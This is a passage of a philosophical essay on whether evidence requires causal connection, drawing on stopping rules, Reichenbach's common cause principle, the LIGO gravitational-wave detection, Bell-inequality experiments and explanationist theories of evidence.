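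The probabilist replies by including the net in the calculation. If e is the catch and i is the information about how it was made, one might take i for granted and compare P(e|h and i) for the two hypotheses. This gives the right answer for Eddington's net, but Kotzen shows that it can fail. Suppose the angler has an assistant who knows what is in the pond and wants her catch to be typical of it. Nine times out of ten, he gives her the wide net if most of the fish are large and a fine net if most are small. He hands her the wide net, and she catches a large fish. Given the net, she was certain to catch a large fish whichever size was more common, so this method treats the catch as no evidence about the pond. But her being given the wide net is itself good evidence that most of the fish are large.

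Kotzen therefore treats i as "just another piece of evidence" and compares the probability of e and i together:

P(e and i|h) = P(e|h and i) × P(i|h).

For the assistant's net this gives 1 × 0.9 against 1 × 0.1, or nine to one in favor of the pond holding mostly large fish. When the choice of net has nothing to do with the pond, P(i|h) is the same for both hypotheses and doesn't affect the ratio. Kotzen's rule also avoids having to decide how much about the process to take for granted. One fact about the process is that it ended with a large fish, and if we took that for granted, the fish could never be evidence of anything.

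The philosopher John Leslie invented a harder case, in which a prisoner survives a firing squad. The shooters either meant to miss or fired at random towards her. If she takes it for granted that she is alive, her survival gives her no evidence that they meant to miss, although it gives a spectator good evidence. Kotzen finds this implausible, and on his rule she has the same evidence as the spectator. Some people argue that an intelligent designer probably set the constants of physics, because almost any other values would have made life impossible. Some philosophers object that we were bound to observe constants that allow life. Kotzen rejects this objection by the same reasoning, though he does not claim that the argument for a designer succeeds.

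### Whether the process is a causal matter

The ordinary formula gives the right answer in all these cases, but only with the right likelihoods, and the causal theorist will ask where they come from. In these examples, they come from what we know about causes. We think that the host opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 because we know that he can see the car, wants to keep the game going and has two doors to choose from. We think that the wide net never brings up a small fish because we know that small fish swim through the holes.

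The contestant in the Monty Hall problem does not need to know what causes the host to open a particular door. Suppose she has picked door 1. One host peeks behind the doors before he opens one, while another follows a card that a stagehand wrote after placing the car. Both open door 3 in half the games with the car behind door 1 and in all the games with the car behind door 2. The two arrangements are causally different, because if a prankster moved the car after the stagehand had written the card, the host who peeks would act on its new position and the host with the card would not. But as long as nobody moves the car, the contestant should switch in both shows, and for the same reason. Her calculation requires only one thing about the host, which is the probability of each action for each position of the car. A viewer who had logged several hundred past games could estimate the 2/3 probability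 of winning by switching without knowing how the host chooses.

Ward gives the causal theorist a better argument. Since nobody can draw a random sample of all ravens, past and future, a researcher has to treat living ravens as representative. To justify that, she would have to look at ravens from every environment that might affect their colour. If those are all black, they already support Ward's causal hypothesis about why ravens are black, so she no longer needs to assume that her sample is unbiased.

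This argument is convincing about ravens, and it probably holds for much of science. It shows that we often can't learn how probable a report is under given conditions without learning about causes. But it concerns how a researcher gets her probabilities. Once she has them, the mechanism behind them makes no further difference to how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. Causal theorists can still hold that nobody could get enough of these probabilities without the concept of cause, but that is a claim about reasoners, not about what it is for evidence to support a hypothesis.

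### Nine heads and three tails

There is also a well-known case in which the process seems to make no difference. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, describes two scientists who watch their student record successes and failures, which we can treat as heads and tails. After nine heads and three tails, they both say "That's enough." They want to know whether the results are evidence against the hypothesis that heads and tails are equally likely. One scientist finds a statistically significant result and the other doesn't, because one had planned to stop after twelve flips and the other after the third tail.

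Each of them calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the hypothesis under test is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant. The scientist who planned twelve flips counts the sequences with nine or more heads. There are 299 of these among the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. For the scientist who was waiting for the third tail, getting nine or more heads means getting at most two tails in the first eleven flips. This happens in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033.

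The likelihood ratios, however, are the same on both plans. Let t be the probability that the coin lands heads. *The likelihood principle*, which traces the example to a 1976 paper by Lindley and Phillips, gives the probability of nine heads and three tails as 220 × t⁹ × (1 − t)³ on the first plan and 55 × t⁹ × (1 − t)³ on the second. The factors differ because nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders, but only 55 of them end with a tail. The factor cancels when we divide the probability for one value of t by the probability for another. On either plan, the results favour t = 3/4 over t = 1/2 by 4.8 to 1.

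Bayesians, who represent opinions as probabilities and update them on the evidence, conclude that the two scientists have the same evidence. The claim that the reason for stopping makes no difference to the evidence is called the stopping rule principle. It follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that proportional likelihoods carry the same information. At a 1959 meeting, whose proceedings appeared in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios, and therefore the probabilities Bayesians end up with, do not depend on a stopping rule, but he disagreed with the Bayesians about what followed from this.

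Unlike the clever arguer, the scientists who stop early hide none of the flips. Each scientist decides to stop based only on flips that we can also see. Once we know those flips, the decision has the same probability whatever the coin's bias is, so P(i|h) in Kotzen's formula cancels. It would not cancel if whoever decided to stop had secretly weighed the coin first.

The two plans differ causally, though, since they would have led to different experiments if the third tail had come earlier or later. A causal theorist who thinks the process matters to evidence must either explain why this difference doesn't or side with the frequentists. The probabilist's general answer is that a fact about the process matters when it is more probable on one hypothesis than on another.

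In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky repeats an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which two medical researchers each cure 70 of 100 patients. One had planned to treat exactly 100. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Yudkowsky says their results are equally good evidence. A reader replied that there might be nineteen others like the second researcher who are still treating patients and will never publish, whereas researchers like the first would have published their failures. This is a fair objection, but it is about missing results. If we know that the other nineteen exist, the fact that they haven't published is also evidence, and the ordinary formula can take it into account.

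### Why frequentists disagree

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to error if used repeatedly, which depends on results that did not occur. Mayo (2025) defends this approach in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (a QRP is a questionable research practice). Her example is a researcher who tests whether an average is zero and keeps sampling until the result looks significant by the standard for a fixed sample size. Even if the average is zero, he will eventually succeed with probability 1. Just two checks, the second on twice as much data, raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. Mayo argues that ignoring the rule for when to stop sampling makes it easy to find evidence of effects that don't exist.

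Bayesians often reply that p-values depend on the experimenter's thoughts. Berger describes a scientist who would collect more data only if his grant came through, so that a statistician can't say whether his result is significant until the funding decision arrives. Mayo calls this a caricature. She argues that if an honest researcher fixed a sample of 100 in advance and got a p-value of 0.02, the p-value is still 0.02, whatever he might have been tempted to do after a disappointing result. Her argument answers Berger's example, but not the case of nine heads and three tails, where both plans are honest and the p-values still differ.

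The Bayesian has a better reply to the researcher who won't stop. Suppose he collects data until they favour one particular alternative over the truth by at least 20 to 1. Every record on which he could stop is then at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the truth. The probabilities of all these records under the alternative add up to at most 1, so under the truth they add up to at most 1/20. He therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting such misleading evidence, however long he continues.

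The researcher waiting for a significant p-value can succeed because a tiny departure from the hypothesis is significant in a very large sample. Berger describes a 1987 experiment in which people tried to influence a random device with their minds. One outcome came up about 50.02% of the time in more than 104 million trials, and the p-value was 0.0003. A Bayesian analysis that gave psychokinesis a starting probability of 50%, and treated every possible size of effect as equally likely, found a 92% probability that there was no effect. Berger thinks the assumption about sizes is unreasonable. If we expect any effect to be tiny, the same data can strongly favour psychokinesis. The result depends on opinions that the data do not settle, which is one reason frequentists want a measure that avoids them.

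Some Bayesians are also open to Mayo's objection. Armitage pointed out that if someone treats all values of an average as equally likely beforehand, a result that is significant by the usual standard will lead her to assign a low probability to the true average being zero or on the other side of zero from the observed one. A researcher who samples until he gets such a result can therefore be sure of misleading her when the true average is zero. But she had given the exact value zero no probability of its own, so the stopping rule isn't the only thing at fault.

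Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, still thinks the objection is good, because the stopping rule principle allows very unreliable experiments to confirm hypotheses strongly and treats experiments of very different reliability as equivalent. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) takes a middle position. It measures reliability by how well a planned experiment can be expected to distinguish between hypotheses, and argues that by this measure both Bayesians and frequentists should reject some stopping rules. It seems right to consider the stopping rule at the planning stage, since someone deciding whether to pay for an experiment should ask when it will end. Once the experiment is over and she can see all the data, the stopping rule should change her conclusion only if it provides information about the hypothesis that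 the data do not.

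## Correlations and their causes in physics

Several of the arguments so far depend on the claim that when two things reliably vary together, some cause makes them do so. If this is true, the same things will nearly always count as evidence under the causal requirement and the probabilistic view, and the two will differ only about why. Physics is a good place to test the claim, because physicists measure correlations very exactly and have found some that nobody can explain by ordinary causes.

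### Reichenbach's principle

Hans Reichenbach stated the claim precisely in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Then, he held, A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C makes each of them more probable, and it screens them off from each other:

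P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C),

with the same equation holding when C is absent. Together these conditions entail that A and B are correlated, which is why philosophers say that a common cause explains a correlation.

The principle applies to patterns of events rather than to single occasions. In the theatre troupe, a correlation over many nights shows that the two actors' illnesses have a common cause. But on a particular night when both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. On the other 12% of such nights, they fell ill separately.

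The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of English words beginning with F, which often have Spanish counterparts beginning with P, such as "fish" and "pez" or "father" and "padre", because both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European. The evidence for common descent is the correlation between the sounds, which need not be similar. Latin "du" regularly corresponds to Armenian "erk", as in "duo" and "erku" (both mean "two"), and linguists treat that as equally good evidence.

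### Russell's attack on causes

Bertrand Russell thought that physics had no use for causes. In his 1912 article "On the Notion of Cause" he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". Weaver quotes this line in *Causation in Physics* in order to disagree with it. Russell was attacking the principle "same cause, same effect". If we describe the cause loosely, as the striking of a match, the principle is false, because a gust of wind may prevent the flame. If we describe it in enough detail to rule out all interference, we have to include the match's whole surroundings, and a state that complicated will probably never occur twice. Physicists avoid the problem by using equations. For bodies that attract each other by gravity, Russell wrote, "there is merely a formula". The formula also works both forwards and backwards in time, so an astronomer can use it to calculate past eclipses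 as easily as future ones.

Russell later changed his mind. Frisch points out in *Causal Explanation in Physics* that by 1927, in *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell held that all science rests on induction and causality, and in 1948 he proposed postulates to try to say what that involves. Many philosophers of physics still hold a narrower version of his early view. They accept that smoking causes cancer but deny that the most fundamental physical theories contain causes.

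If they are right, the causal requirement faces a serious problem, since physicists plainly have evidence. Counting everything that physics connects with an event as one of its causes would not solve it. The equations for light and other waves make an event depend on the whole region from which a signal could have reached it in time. The philosopher Hartry Field imagines Sara putting out a fire with a hose while Sam sits beside her and prays. Sam's prayer is in that region too, so he would count as having helped. A causal connection this broad would link almost any two events, which was the difficulty with the comet and the lottery win.

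### A point of light

In *No Place for Causes?*, Frisch replies to Russell's followers with the example of a person who sees a point of light in the night sky and infers that there is a star. She could derive the star's existence from the laws of electromagnetism and the present state of the world only if she knew the electromagnetic field over an enormous region. If the star is 100 light years away, the light that left it at the same time as the light she sees has spread over a sphere 100 light years in radius. She knows the field only at her eyes or telescope, which is not enough to derive anything about a star from the laws.

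According to Frisch, she reasons to a common cause instead. The light has nearly the same brightness and mix of colours wherever and whenever people observe it, and it comes from directions that fit a single moving object. Light reaching two separate telescopes even matches closely enough for astronomers to combine it into an interference pattern. Frisch compares this with a series of bank robberies in which the police find a similar plastic toy at every scene, a fact they have kept secret. They infer that one gang committed all the robberies, because separate gangs would be unlikely to leave similar toys by chance.

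Frisch puts the inference in terms of likelihoods, following the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let F₁ and F₂ be the light observed on two occasions. Then

P(F₁ and F₂ | a star and random initial fields) is much greater than P(F₁ and F₂ | random initial fields).

Frisch assumes random initial fields, meaning that the incoming fields were as uncorrelated as the observations allow, to exclude another explanation of the light that seems to come from a star. The equations also allow light that no star has emitted. Long ago, very weak waves in widely separated parts of space could have been coordinated so exactly that they converged on the place where the star seems to be, passed through it and spread out again. An observer on Earth would see exactly what she sees now. Frisch rejects this explanation because it accounts for one correlation by an earlier and more widely scattered one.

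Ney (2016), in *Commentary for an Author-Meets-Critics Session on Causal Reasoning in Physics*, objects that this shows only that we need causal reasoning when our information is limited. Someone who knew the laws and the complete present state of the universe could calculate whether there had been a star. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that fundamental physics contains causes, but it matters much less to a theory of evidence, because only people with limited information need ampliative inference.

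### One signal at two detectors

The first detection of a gravitational wave is a more exact example of the same reasoning. On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO), at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, recorded nearly the same signal. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and registers tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. The signal's frequency rose from 35 to 250 cycles a second in about a fifth of a second, and then the signal died away.

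The gravitational-wave signal reached the Livingston detector first and the Hanford detector about 6.9 milliseconds later. Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, and light needs about 10 milliseconds to cover the 3,000 kilometres between the sites, so a delay longer than 10 milliseconds would have ruled out a single wave. The measured delay fits a wave that arrived at about 46° to the line joining the detectors, since the cosine of 46° is about 0.69. That angle places the source on a ring in the sky. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) narrows the location to about 600 square degrees, mainly from the delay.

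Both detectors are noisy, so the physicists had to estimate how often unrelated noise would produce such a match. They shifted one detector's record in time against the other's by more than a wave's travel time and searched again, so any match they found had to be accidental. Repeating this with many different shifts gave them the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of accidental matches from sixteen days of data, and none was as strong as the real one. *GW150914* (2016), named after the event, puts the rate of such false alarms below one in 203,000 years, which means a chance of less than 1 in 4.6 million over sixteen days of observation. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used three times as much data. This allowed about three times as many shifts, each of a record three times as long, and lowered the limit to one in about 1.7 million years.

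This calculation estimates how probable the match would be if the two records were unrelated. It needs no theory of what causes the noise, which seems to favour the probabilistic view. But a single disturbance, such as a burst of radio interference, can affect both detectors at once. Shifting the records would separate its two traces, so the method cannot show how often this happens. The physicists therefore checked seismometers, magnetometers, radio receivers and other instruments at each site. To know which likelihoods to calculate, they had to know a good deal about what can affect a detector.

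Physicists identified the source of the signal by comparing possible causes. Two objects circling each other and merging would produce a signal that rises as this one did. A pair of neutron stars would not have had enough mass, and a neutron star with a black hole would have merged at a much lower frequency. The signal's decay also fitted a newly formed black hole settling into a stable state. The best explanation was therefore a pair of merging black holes.

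Even a very small false-alarm rate is not evidence against a wave without a source, because a wave that came in from the distant past, converged and spread out again would have crossed both detectors with the same delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* says that physicists reject this explanation because it would need absurdly strong initial correlations between remote parts of space. So the inference to a source, like the inference to the star, depends on the assumption that initial conditions are random.

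### Whether initial randomness is about causes

If the assumption that initial conditions are random is itself a claim about causes, Frisch's examples support the causal view. If it is a claim only about how the world began, the probabilist can include it among her probabilities without mentioning causes.

Paul Horwich, David Papineau and Frank Arntzenius derive a version of Reichenbach's principle from the assumption that the early universe was chaotic on the smallest scale, so that separate regions were uncorrelated. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and that no influence travels faster than light. Event A then depends only on the early state of the region from which light could have reached it, and event B depends only on the early state of its own region. If the regions do not overlap, their states are independent, so A and B are independent. If they overlap, A and B can be correlated,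 but only through the part the regions share. Given the complete state of that part, whatever else A depends on is independent of whatever else B depends on, so that state screens A off from B.

Others think this is backwards. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argue that the initial states of separate things are uncorrelated because they have no common cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also calls initial randomness a causal assumption. The assumption concerns background factors that we often cannot observe, so the statistics of what we do observe cannot confirm or refute it.

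Frisch adds an argument about the direction of time. Light spreading out from a star is as coordinated as light converging on one would be, and the equations allow both equally. Yet the philosopher John Earman, who is sceptical about causes in physics, says that a wave converging on an antenna from space would be nearly miraculous. Frisch asks what justifies this. A ball released slightly to the left of a roof's ridge rolls down the left side, but it would not have been miraculous for the ball to start on the right. If initial randomness is likewise merely how things started, a converging wave would not be miraculous either. It seems so only to someone who expects correlations to have causes in their past.

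This is a good point against Earman's wording, but a probabilist need not use it. She can say that converging waves are very improbable given what we have learned about the world, and that outgoing waves are not. Thomas Blanchard, who reviewed Frisch's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that the universe may simply have begun in a random state, with no further explanation. He also points out that a basic causal arrow needs explaining. We would want to know why it runs from past to future, and why the starting states of separate things usually have no common cause.

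Pearl is right that we often cannot test the assumption with the data we have, but that does not make it causal. A claim about the average height of an unrecorded population is also untestable, and it is still statistical. In the derivation from early chaos, the laws work equally well in both directions of time, and the difference between past and future comes only from assuming randomness at one end. An astronomer who accepts that assumption will get the same probability for the star whether she interprets it causally or statistically. So the statistical reading seems to be enough for the inference, although it leaves open what justifies her in assuming randomness.

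### Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton thinks that causal talk adds only labels to physics. In a 2003 paper, he argued that the principle of causality either restricts what the sciences may hold, in which case some successful theory will turn out to violate it, or restricts nothing, in which case "cause" is an "empty honorific". One can resist this dilemma by denying that a useful principle has to apply everywhere.

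Norton (2009), in *Is There an Independent Principle of Causality in Physics?*, argues that calling a common assumption about scattered light "causal" gives physicists a feeling of security but no further information. When light strikes a material such as glass, it makes the electric charges inside move, and they send out light of their own. Physicists assume that this scattered light never comes before the light that strikes the glass, and they often call the assumption "causality". According to Norton, the assumption follows from choosing to consider only cases in which the charges start at rest, like a buoy in calm water that does not start to bob until a wave arrives.

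He also argues that a general causal principle would lead to a contradiction. Imagine a universe that contains only two processes. In process A, a wave strikes a piece of glass and scatters. Process B is A in reverse, so waves converge from all sides on charges already moving, the charges come to rest, and a single wave departs. The equations allow both. Every property of A has a mirror image in B, so if the later states of A depend on its earlier states, by the same standard the earlier states of B depend on its later ones. A principle that effects never come before their causes would hold for one process and fail for the other, and no physical difference would determine which.

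Frisch answers that this argument assumes its conclusion. It treats A and B as mirror images in every respect, which follows only if the equations describe all the physical properties of a process. A believer in causes denies that they do. She can say that causes run forward in time in both processes, so that one wave causes many in A and many waves together cause one in B. A and B then differ in causal structure, and there is no contradiction.

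Frisch is right about that, but Norton's universe is still awkward for him. Suppose observers in it detect two pieces of the converging wave in process B. The pieces match, as two samples of light from one star do, so the observers infer that something in the past emitted both. They are wrong, because the pieces did not come from a common source but are heading to the same place. Drawing the causal arrows forwards or backwards does not help them. Their inference fails because initial randomness is false in their universe, and ours succeeds because initial randomness is true in our universe, or close enough to true.

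Frisch has a further reply to the charge that "cause" is an empty label. He says it matters little what we call this way of reasoning, so long as we admit that it treats past and future differently and goes beyond what the laws and our observations imply. He adds that people who call the same reasoning causal in medicine should call it causal in physics. The second point is fair, but the first concedes a good deal to Norton, since it means that the reasoning could work under another name.

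Norton calls his theory of evidence the material theory of induction. He illustrates it with two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. They have the same logical form, but only the first is good, because samples of a chemical element are generally alike in such properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. On Norton's theory, local facts like these license inductive inferences, and no universal rule does, whether it concerns logical form, probability or causes. The licensing facts need evidence of their own, which other local facts license. Norton accepts that this has no bottom level and thinks that the facts support one another, like the stones of an arch.

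Norton's theory fits the case of the star well. The licensing facts would be that compact bodies emit light of this kind and that light arriving from different parts of space is otherwise uncoordinated. The theory also explains why neither causal theorists nor their opponents have found a formula that covers every case. But it gives little help when people disagree about which facts license an inference. A causal theorist can accept that local facts license inferences and claim that the relevant facts are always about causes. To answer her, Norton needs an inference licensed by a fact that is plainly not causal.

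### Sea levels and bread prices

Sober's best-known example may be a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the past two centuries, so years with above-average sea levels mostly have above-average bread prices, though neither affects the other. Sober supposes that they have no common cause either. The sea has risen for local and climatic reasons, and bread has become more expensive for economic ones. If he is right, the principle is false as a general claim.

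Whether the price of bread in Britain is evidence of the sea level in Venice depends on what else we know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is "high" in 10% of years in the first century of the records and 90% in the second, that the same is true of the sea level, and that the two are independent within each century. Somebody picks an undated page at random from the British records and asks how high the sea was in Venice that year. Before she reads the page, the probability of a high sea level is 50%. If the page shows a high price, there is a 90% chance that the year is in the second century, and the probability of a high sea level rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

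The price is therefore good evidence about the sea level for someone who does not know the year. Once she learns which century the page is from, she can learn nothing more about the sea level from the price. The date screens off the price from the sea level, just as the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, but a date does not cause anything. She can infer something about the date from the price, and something about the sea level from the date, because she knows the history of both prices and sea levels.

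She also should not use the price to forecast the sea. A bad harvest that raises the price of bread next year gives her no reason to expect higher water in Venice, because she already knows what year it will be. The economist Kevin Hoover has objected to Sober on related grounds. Two series that keep rising are not repeated samples from a fixed set of probabilities, so the share of years in which both are high does not show that they are correlated in Reichenbach's sense. This objection may save Reichenbach's principle, but it does not save the causal requirement, because the woman with the undated page still has a reason to expect a high sea level, and she would be right 82% of the time.

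A defender can say that her evidence includes her knowledge of the history of both series, which she acquired through causal routes. That is true, but he gave the same answer about Lynn's conference and the game-show contestant, and giving it means abandoning the claim that the price itself must be causally connected with the sea.

### Entangled particles

In the bread example, each series has its own causes, and the date accounts for the correlation between the two series. Quantum mechanics has correlations that cannot be explained this way.

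Physicists can prepare two particles in an entangled state and send them to distant laboratories. An experimenter in each laboratory chooses a direction and measures the particle's spin along it, which always gives +1 or −1. For a standard entangled state, +1 and −1 are equally likely in each laboratory, whatever the direction. But if both experimenters choose the same direction, the results are always opposite, so someone who sees +1 in one laboratory can be certain of −1 in the other. If the directions differ by 45°, the results are opposite about 85% of the time, so one result is still strong evidence of the other.

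The obvious explanation is that the particles left their source with opposite instructions, much as two gloves from a pair are already left and right when they are packed in separate boxes. The source would then be a common cause, and a complete description of what it gave each particle would screen off one result from the other. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that this explanation has testable consequences. A 1969 version of his argument is short enough to give in full.

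Let the left laboratory choose between two directions and the right between two others. Suppose that each particle carries a settled answer for each direction, A or A′ on the left and B or B′ on the right, and that every answer is +1 or −1. Consider the quantity

A × B + A × B′ + A′ × B − A′ × B′ = A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2, and if they differ, it is the other way round. Either way the whole quantity is +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. The same limit holds if the source fixes only a probability for each answer, so long as the source screens off the two sides from each other. The argument also assumes that a laboratory's choice of direction affects neither the other particle nor the instructions, and that whatever determines the instructions does not influence the choice.

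Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for suitable directions. The average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between them:

| Left direction | Right direction | Angle between them | Average product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 45° | 45° | −0.71 |
| 0° | −45° | 45° | −0.71 |
| 90° | 45° | 45° | −0.71 |
| 90° | −45° | 135° | +0.71 |

The sum of the first three correlations minus the fourth is about −2.83. Its magnitude, 2√2, is the largest that quantum mechanics allows.

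Experiments since the 1970s have found values above 2, but the early ones left loopholes. Either the laboratories were close enough for a signal at the speed of light to pass between them before the measurements finished, or the detectors missed so many particles that the recorded ones might have been unrepresentative. In 2015 a group at Delft in the Netherlands closed both loopholes in one experiment, using single electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. In 245 trials they measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, closed both loopholes with photons that year, with much greater statistical significance.

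The source of a pair of photons is a cause of both results, since without it there would be no photons to measure, but it does not screen them off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against confusing having a shared source with being screened off by it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already imagined a case outside quantum physics, in which a factory's process produces a useful chemical 80% of the time, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Even after we know that the process has started, finding the pollutant raises the probability of the chemical from 80% to 100%. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, but entangled particles behave enough like it to weaken that objection.

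Some philosophers think Reichenbach's principle could still survive. *Common Cause Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that Bell's inequality follows if a *single* common cause has to account for the results in all directions. It leaves open whether each pair of directions might have its own common cause that meets the other conditions. Rédei, in *Assessing the status of the common cause principle*, argues that we have no strictly empirical evidence against the principle. This is a weak defence of a causal theory of evidence. It shows that nobody has excluded every possible cause, but physicists predict one result from the other with great confidence without knowing of any cause that would explain the correlation.

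Another possible explanation is that one measurement affects the other particle faster than light, or that something influences both the particles and the choice of directions. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens showed in 2015 that every ordinary causal explanation of this kind needs fine-tuning. The laboratories cannot use entangled particles to send messages, since the results on one side have the same frequencies whatever the other side does. Any influence between them would have to be balanced so exactly that it never showed up in those frequencies. A drug that raised the risk of a disease by one route and lowered it by exactly the same amount by another would also seem to have no effect, and a doctor would need good reason to believe in such a balance.

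Spekkens and others have since developed quantum causal models, which keep the shared source as a cause but change the rule for what a common cause does. The source passes on a joint quantum state rather than fixing separate probabilities for each particle, so ordinary screening off no longer applies. With these models, a causal theorist can say that entangled results have a common cause, but she can no longer use Reichenbach's equation to define the sort of shared source that evidence requires. She cannot accept every shared source, because then two televisions on the same power supply would be evidence about each other's programmes. Nor can she require the source to screen off, because then one entangled particle would be no evidence about the other. She needs a condition in between, and the quantum models supply one by specifying which joint probabilities a source can produce.

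The Delft electrons had no shared source. Each electron emitted a photon, and the photons met at a station between the two diamonds. The physicists counted only the trials in which detectors there registered the photons in a particular way, and in those trials the electrons were entangled although they had never met. The detectors' signal was a common effect of the electrons and, as with the game-show contestant and the car, a shared effect makes one fact evidence of another. No ordinary selection of trials could have pushed the result above 2, because the physicists timed the signal so that the choice of directions could not influence it. A defender of the causal requirement can again reply that the signal belongs to the evidence, and that the electrons helped to cause the signal. The requirement then holds only for the evidence as a whole, and it allows one electron's result to support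 a belief about the other even though neither result caused the other and they had no common cause.

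## Whether explanation can take the place of causation

Physicists explain why entangled particles give opposite results by citing their joint quantum state, although nobody has found an ordinary cause that screens off one result from the other. On the explanatory view, evidence needs only this looser kind of link to a hypothesis. Xanthippe's widowhood was one case of explanation without causation. The philosopher Marc Lange gives a mathematical one, in which a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children. The fact that 23 is not divisible by three explains her failure, but that fact is not an event that could cause anything.

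### A probable connection

Achinstein, who denied that Mark Spitz's swim is evidence that he has drowned, developed this view most fully in *The Book of Evidence* (2001). An explanatory connection holds between e and h if h explains e, e explains h, or something else explains both. A true fact e is then evidence for h, given what else we know, only if

P(there is an explanatory connection between e and h | e) > 1/2,

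and e must not already entail h. Since only truths can explain or have explanations, h must also be more probable than not. Swimming would explain Spitz's drowning, but he is probably still alive. High probability is not enough either. If we learn that the basketball player Michael Jordan eats a certain breakfast cereal, it is practically certain that he will not become pregnant, but the cereal has nothing to do with it.

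The falling barometer meets this condition. It falls on 2,400 of the 8,000 days, and on 1,440 of those the low pressure explains both the fall and a storm, so the probability of an explanatory connection is 60%. The positive test for a rare disease does not meet it, because the probability that illness explains the result is under 2%. Achinstein wants evidence to be a good reason for belief, so he can accept that the positive test is not evidence in his sense. But the result gives some support to the hypothesis that the patient is ill, which is why a doctor would order a second test. For evidence in the weak sense, we should drop the threshold of 1/2 and require only an explanatory connection.

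The undated page of bread prices is a counterexample to that demand if Sober is right about it. A high price of bread in Britain and a high sea level in Venice do not explain each other, and nothing else explains both. Yet the price raises the probability of a high sea level from 50% to 82%. The late date seems only to point to the economic and climatic histories that explain these facts, rather than to explain them itself. Lynn's conference does not explain Ben's theft either. So requiring an explanatory connection works better than requiring a causal one for entangled particles, but both requirements fail when background knowledge alone connects two facts.

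### What a good explanation adds

In inference to the best explanation, how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence counts as a reason to believe it. Gilbert Harman named the method in 1965, but it is much older. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, quotes Darwin, who argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts as well as natural selection does. Lange lists Achinstein, who requires an explanatory connection between evidence and hypothesis, among the method's critics, so someone can require that connection without counting the quality of an explanation as a further reason for belief.

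Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, argued in 2013 that explanation deserves no extra credit. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They hold that O screens off E from H:

P(H|O and E) = P(H|O).

Roche and Sober's *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* uses smoking as its example. Suppose that in a large random sample of people over 50, 30% had smoked heavily before that age, but 70% of those who got lung cancer after 50 had. Joe is over 50 and was not in the sample, so we think the probability that he smoked heavily is about 30%. When we learn that he has lung cancer, we raise it to about 70%. Then we learn that if he did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think the probability should stay at about 70%, because this information doesn't change our estimate of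 how many lung cancer patients smoked heavily.

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in 1959 that a gene might give people both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer. If so, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but his cancer would be just as good evidence that he smoked as if smoking caused cancer. Giving up smoking, however, would lower cancer rates if smoking causes cancer, but not if the gene causes both.

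Roche and Sober also give an example that does not rely on a sample. Jack and Jill are either full siblings or father and daughter, and Jack has one copy of a rare gene. Either way, the probability that Jill has it too is 0.5. If we then learn that Jack's having the gene would explain Jill's having it, we can conclude that he is her father, but the probability stays at 0.5.

One could object that a fact can be screened off and still be evidence, as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm even though air pressure screens it off. Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, answer that defenders of inference to the best explanation treat explanation as fundamental, and not merely as evidence. If people in red vests answered questions correctly more often than others, a red vest would be evidence of a correct answer, but nobody would treat red vests as fundamental to inference.

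### Three replies

McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, accept the formula for cases like Joe's, where we have plenty of data on frequencies. They argue that explanation matters in another way, by making a probability more resilient, or less likely to change with new evidence. In their example, Sally and Tom draw ten balls from an urn of a thousand, and five are blue and five red. Both give the next ball a probability of 0.5 of being blue. But Sally also knows that balls of this kind explode if stored in unequal numbers. If they put the balls back and the next ten are all blue, Tom should revise his probability and Sally should not. Roche and Sober reply that Sally's knowledge about the explosion makes her probability resilient, and that having an explanation adds nothing. They seem right, because someone who knew on good authority that the numbers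 were equal, but not why, could hold to 0.5 as firmly as Sally.

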